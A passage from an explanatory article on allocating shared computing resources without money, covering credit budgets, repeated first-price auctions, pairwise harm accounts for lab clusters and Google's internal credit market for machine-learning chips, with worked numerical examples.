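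In general, each user keeps at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of what the proportionally fair division would give them. Cole and co-authors also showed that, with $n$ users and many resources, no rule that makes honesty optimal can guarantee everyone more than $(n+1)/2n$ of that amount, which is three-quarters for two users and close to half for many. Zeng and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and train a neural network to find divisions that waste less.

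### Budgets of credits

When people use a resource repeatedly, the operator can charge them in a less wasteful way, because they can give up future use instead of wasting part of today's. The operator gives users credits that they can spend only on this resource, and they bid those credits for each turn.

Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer showed how to convert a scheme that charges money into one that charges credits. According to Lin and colleagues, the method preserves the original scheme's efficiency, except for a loss per round that becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows.

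Suppose Ann and Ben, from the example with urgent and routine jobs, bid for each day in a second-price auction. The winner pays 10 if both jobs are urgent and 2 otherwise, so each of them pays 2 a day on average. The operator therefore gives each of them 2,000 credits for 1,000 days.

Ann's total payment would typically differ from 2,000 by about 100, or 5 per cent. Over 100,000 days the typical difference is 1,000 in 200,000, or 0.5 per cent. An honest user therefore rarely runs out of credits much before the end or has many left over. If Ann bids 10 every day, she spends 3.5 a day and runs out after about 570 days. She gets about 2,570 from the machine in that time and nothing afterwards, whereas honest bidding would have brought her about 4,000.

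The operator has to know how the values vary to choose the 2,000. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) studies a version in which the operator doesn't need to know anything about values and nobody has to report them. Each user starts with a budget of credits, the highest bidder in each round wins, and the credits the winner bid disappear.

Csóka proves that a user with an equal share among $n$ users can secure, per round and in the long run,

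$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1, \dots, V_n)\big],$$

where the $V$s are independent draws from that user's own distribution of values. Ann can therefore secure half of 8, or 4 a day, compared with 3 if the machine went to a random person. If her job were always worth the same, she would get only an equal share of the days, because she would have no reason to prefer one day to another.

The guarantee holds even if all the others pool their information and bid against Ann. It depends on winners paying their own bids, which makes the number of opponents irrelevant. In a second-price auction, two rivals who both outbid Ann would drive up each other's price and use up their credits, while a ring that submitted only one high bid would pay what Ann bid.

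Since users can't compare their values, Csóka measures efficiency by asking whether some other allocation could make everybody better off in the same proportion. Once there are enough rounds, no allocation, even one chosen with full knowledge of the values, could raise every user's result by more than 28.3 per cent above any equilibrium of this auction. But securing the guarantee takes some skill, because the right bid depends on the user's distribution of values, the user's share of the remaining credits and the number of rounds left.

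### Accounts of harm between each pair

Lin and colleagues (October 2026) keep a separate account of the harm each user does to each of the others, instead of giving users a single budget to spend as they like. They consider laboratories that share a computing cluster, which runs one job per period. Each laboratory receives a new job every period. A job that doesn't run may wait, but it expires with a fixed probability before the next period. Only the laboratory knows what its jobs are worth and how many are waiting.

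Each of the $n$ laboratories reports how many of its waiting jobs are among the most valuable $1/n$ of all the jobs it receives. With ten laboratories, that means the top tenth. The operator chooses at random among the laboratories that report at least one such job, and the chosen laboratory runs its most valuable job. If all report zero, the cluster is idle for that period. The operator doesn't need to know what any job is worth, and the laboratories don't need a common scale for urgency.

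Suppose Ann and Ben use this scheme for jobs that can't wait, and the top half of each person's jobs count as urgent. Before anyone reports, Ben has a 3/8 chance of running an urgent job on a given day. He has an urgent job on half of all days, and on half of those Ann has one too and wins half the time. If Ann reports an urgent job, Ben's chance falls to 1/4 and her debt to him rises by 1/8. If she doesn't, his chance rises to 1/2 and her debt falls by 1/8. As in Athey and Segal's trade, the account records only the difference from what everyone expected.

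Ben reports second, so his report affects Ann only on days when she has claimed an urgent job. On those days, he owes her 1/4 if he claims one too, and gets a credit of 1/4 if he doesn't.

An honest user's debts rise as often as they fall. If Ann claims an urgent job every day, her debt to Ben rises by 1/8 a day. If the debt limit is 5, she exceeds it after 41 days, and the operator then treats her report as zero until her debt is back within the limit. From then on her claims count only every other day, which is how often an honest user would make them.

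The debt limit has to be high enough not to stop honest users who have a run of urgent jobs. Over 10,000 days, an honest user's debt typically moves about 12.5 in either direction, so a limit of 40 would rarely stop anybody. That limit would also cap Ben's loss from Ann's false claims at about 40 of the 3,750 jobs he expects to run. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so it shrinks relative to the total number of jobs as the periods add up.

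Lin and colleagues prove that, apart from this small loss, a user who reports honestly gets at least a fixed fraction of their ideal, even if all the others conspire. The ideal is the value the user would get by running the best $1/n$ of their jobs. This guarantees honest users a minimum value, but it doesn't make honest reporting an equilibrium. A laboratory whose valuable jobs arrive only half as often as the rule expects could gain by reporting only those jobs. With the cluster less busy, the other laboratories' queues would clear sooner and its own valuable jobs would run more often.

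The proof also assumes that jobs arrive independently from one period to the next. A laboratory whose important jobs all arrive before the same conference deadline might reach its debt limit when it needs the cluster most.

### Why about 63 per cent is the limit

The guaranteed fraction depends on how long jobs can wait. Suppose that they can't wait at all, and that each of $n$ users has a valuable job with probability $1/n$ in each period. One valuable job arrives per period on average, so the ideal would require the cluster to run one every time. But with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$ nobody has one. In other periods several arrive together, and all but one of them are lost. Even a planner who could see everything would therefore run only a fraction

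$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^n$$

of the ideal. This is 75 per cent for two users and 65 per cent for ten, and it approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, as the number grows. Lin and colleagues' scheme matches what such a planner could guarantee, apart from the loss already described.

If jobs can wait, those that lose out in a busy period run in empty periods, and the fraction approaches 100 per cent as jobs last longer. Drawing a user at random each period does far worse. With 200 users and a one-in-ten chance each period that a waiting job expires, a valuable job would have at most a 5 per cent chance of running.

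### Estimating harm by simulation

Waiting jobs also make the accounts hard to calculate, because a claim today can delay other people's jobs for many periods. Lin and colleagues estimate the harm instead. For each report, the operator simulates the future twice with the same random arrivals and expirations, starting once from Ann's actual report and once from a random report of the kind an honest user would send. The estimated effect of Ann's report on Ben is the difference in the number of valuable jobs he runs between the two simulations.

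The operator can stop as soon as the two runs have identical queues, because the runs will be identical from then on. This happens quickly, since the jobs that made them different either run or expire. A single estimate may be far from the true value, but the errors average out over many periods. For an honest user the two starting reports have the same distribution, so the estimated debts average zero. The operator also caps the number of jobs a user can report, so that nobody can slow the simulations down by claiming thousands. The work per period grows with the square of the number of users but, on average, not with the number of periods.

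Csóka's 2025 scheme for users who report their own distributions keeps similar accounts when it runs over many rounds without money. It is harsher, because anyone who owes another person more than the limit loses every later turn. In the earlier example with three people who want one object, the first person can secure an average of 3.67 per round in the long run. The guarantee approaches that level slowly, and is still below zero after 200 rounds and only about 2.7 per round after 10,000. Csóka expects better techniques to reduce the shortfall.

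### Prices in credits at Google

None of these proofs shows whether people will use such a scheme. The largest working example is Google's internal market for the chips that train machine-learning models, described in *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026). The market allocates several hundred thousand chips and has several thousand daily users.

Google used to divide these chips among its business units every three or six months. Now each team receives a steady income of credits. Users put their jobs in a queue as before, and software turns the team's queue, balance and settings into a bid. The market recalculates prices about once a minute, and teams pay every five minutes for the chips they have used. To limit price swings, the market lets a team bid only what it could afford to keep paying for two hours.

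The market sets the price so that teams want exactly as many chips as are available. Suppose there are 100 chips. One team wants 60 and offers 600 credits, while two others want 100 each and offer 300 and 100 credits. At a price of 10 credits per chip, they get 60, 30 and 10 chips. If the first team used one chip fewer, another team would take it for about 10 credits. The price is therefore an estimate of the harm that using one more chip does to others, which is what that chip is worth to a team that has to do without it. Google doesn't have to estimate this harm separately, because it can infer it from the other teams' bids.

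As with any uniform price, a large user pays more than the total loss it causes. Without the first team, the price would be 4 and the others would share all 100 chips. If their bids measure what chips are worth to them, the first team's presence reduces the value they get by about 367 credits. That would be its VCG payment, but it pays 600. The difference matters little when no team is large enough to move the price, as Sivan and colleagues assume in their proofs.

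A price in credits measures value only as well as the credit budgets do. Google's central managers give each business unit a market weight, which fixes its total purchasing power, and the unit pays for it in real money. The unit's own managers then divide credits among their teams. If a unit with a weight of 1,000 issues 500 credits an hour, each is worth 2 on the common market, and if it issues 1,000, each is worth 1. A team that outbids another may have a more important job or a manager who gave it more credits. Sivan and colleagues consider this acceptable inside a company, where senior managers can settle disagreements about what is valuable.

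Business units also keep preferential access to chips they bought earlier, which weakens the link between price and harm. A unit that owns 50 chips and buys another 50 at 10 credits each charges its own teams the average price of 5. Those teams may then run jobs worth 6 credits per chip on chips that a team elsewhere would have paid 10 for.

Letting the price move still improves on schemes that charge the same for a chip-hour at all times. Sivan and colleagues compare their market with one such scheme, Karma. Suppose two teams share two chips for two rounds. A chip is worth 10 to the first team in the first round and 1 in the second, and the reverse for the second team. A scheme that counts only hours treats the teams alike and gives each of them one chip per round, so each gets a total value of 11. If each team takes both chips in the round when it needs them, each gets 20. Prices that follow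 demand give teams a reason to make that exchange. But a team that needs chips when everyone else does gets less for its credits. If it pays 25 per cent more per chip than the average price, the market guarantees it only 80 per cent of its proportional share.

Sivan and colleagues compared the marketplace with a conventional pool of similar size for one popular type of chip. On average, jobs occupied 93 per cent of the chips in the marketplace and 75 per cent in the conventional pool. Jobs that filled spare chips, without any priority from the company, accounted for 5.67 per cent in the marketplace and 33.5 per cent in the conventional pool. The marketplace could also borrow chips that other parts of Google held in reserve, because it could return them within minutes. Over ten weeks, these added at least 25 per cent to its capacity. When a new type of chip arrived, it was cheap at first,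 and teams moved to it without being told to until its price nearly matched that of the older type.

These figures are encouraging, but Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random, and work that is easy to interrupt suits the marketplace better. Occupancy measures how busy the chips are, not how valuable the jobs are. The marketplace interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed allocations do, and in about 10 per cent of cases a team has enough credits for its chips but can't get them in the data centre it needs.

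Some users could also exploit the rules. A business unit could issue many credits, save them, and then issue new ones more slowly so that the saved credits gained value. A team could queue an enormous job that is unlikely ever to start. Its bid would raise everyone else's price, but the team would pay nothing, because the market charges only for chips in use. Sivan and colleagues considered VCG payments as a remedy for the second problem, because a job that displaced nothing would then not affect anyone's bill. But two jobs using identical chips at the same time could then have different prices, which they thought users would find hard to understand.
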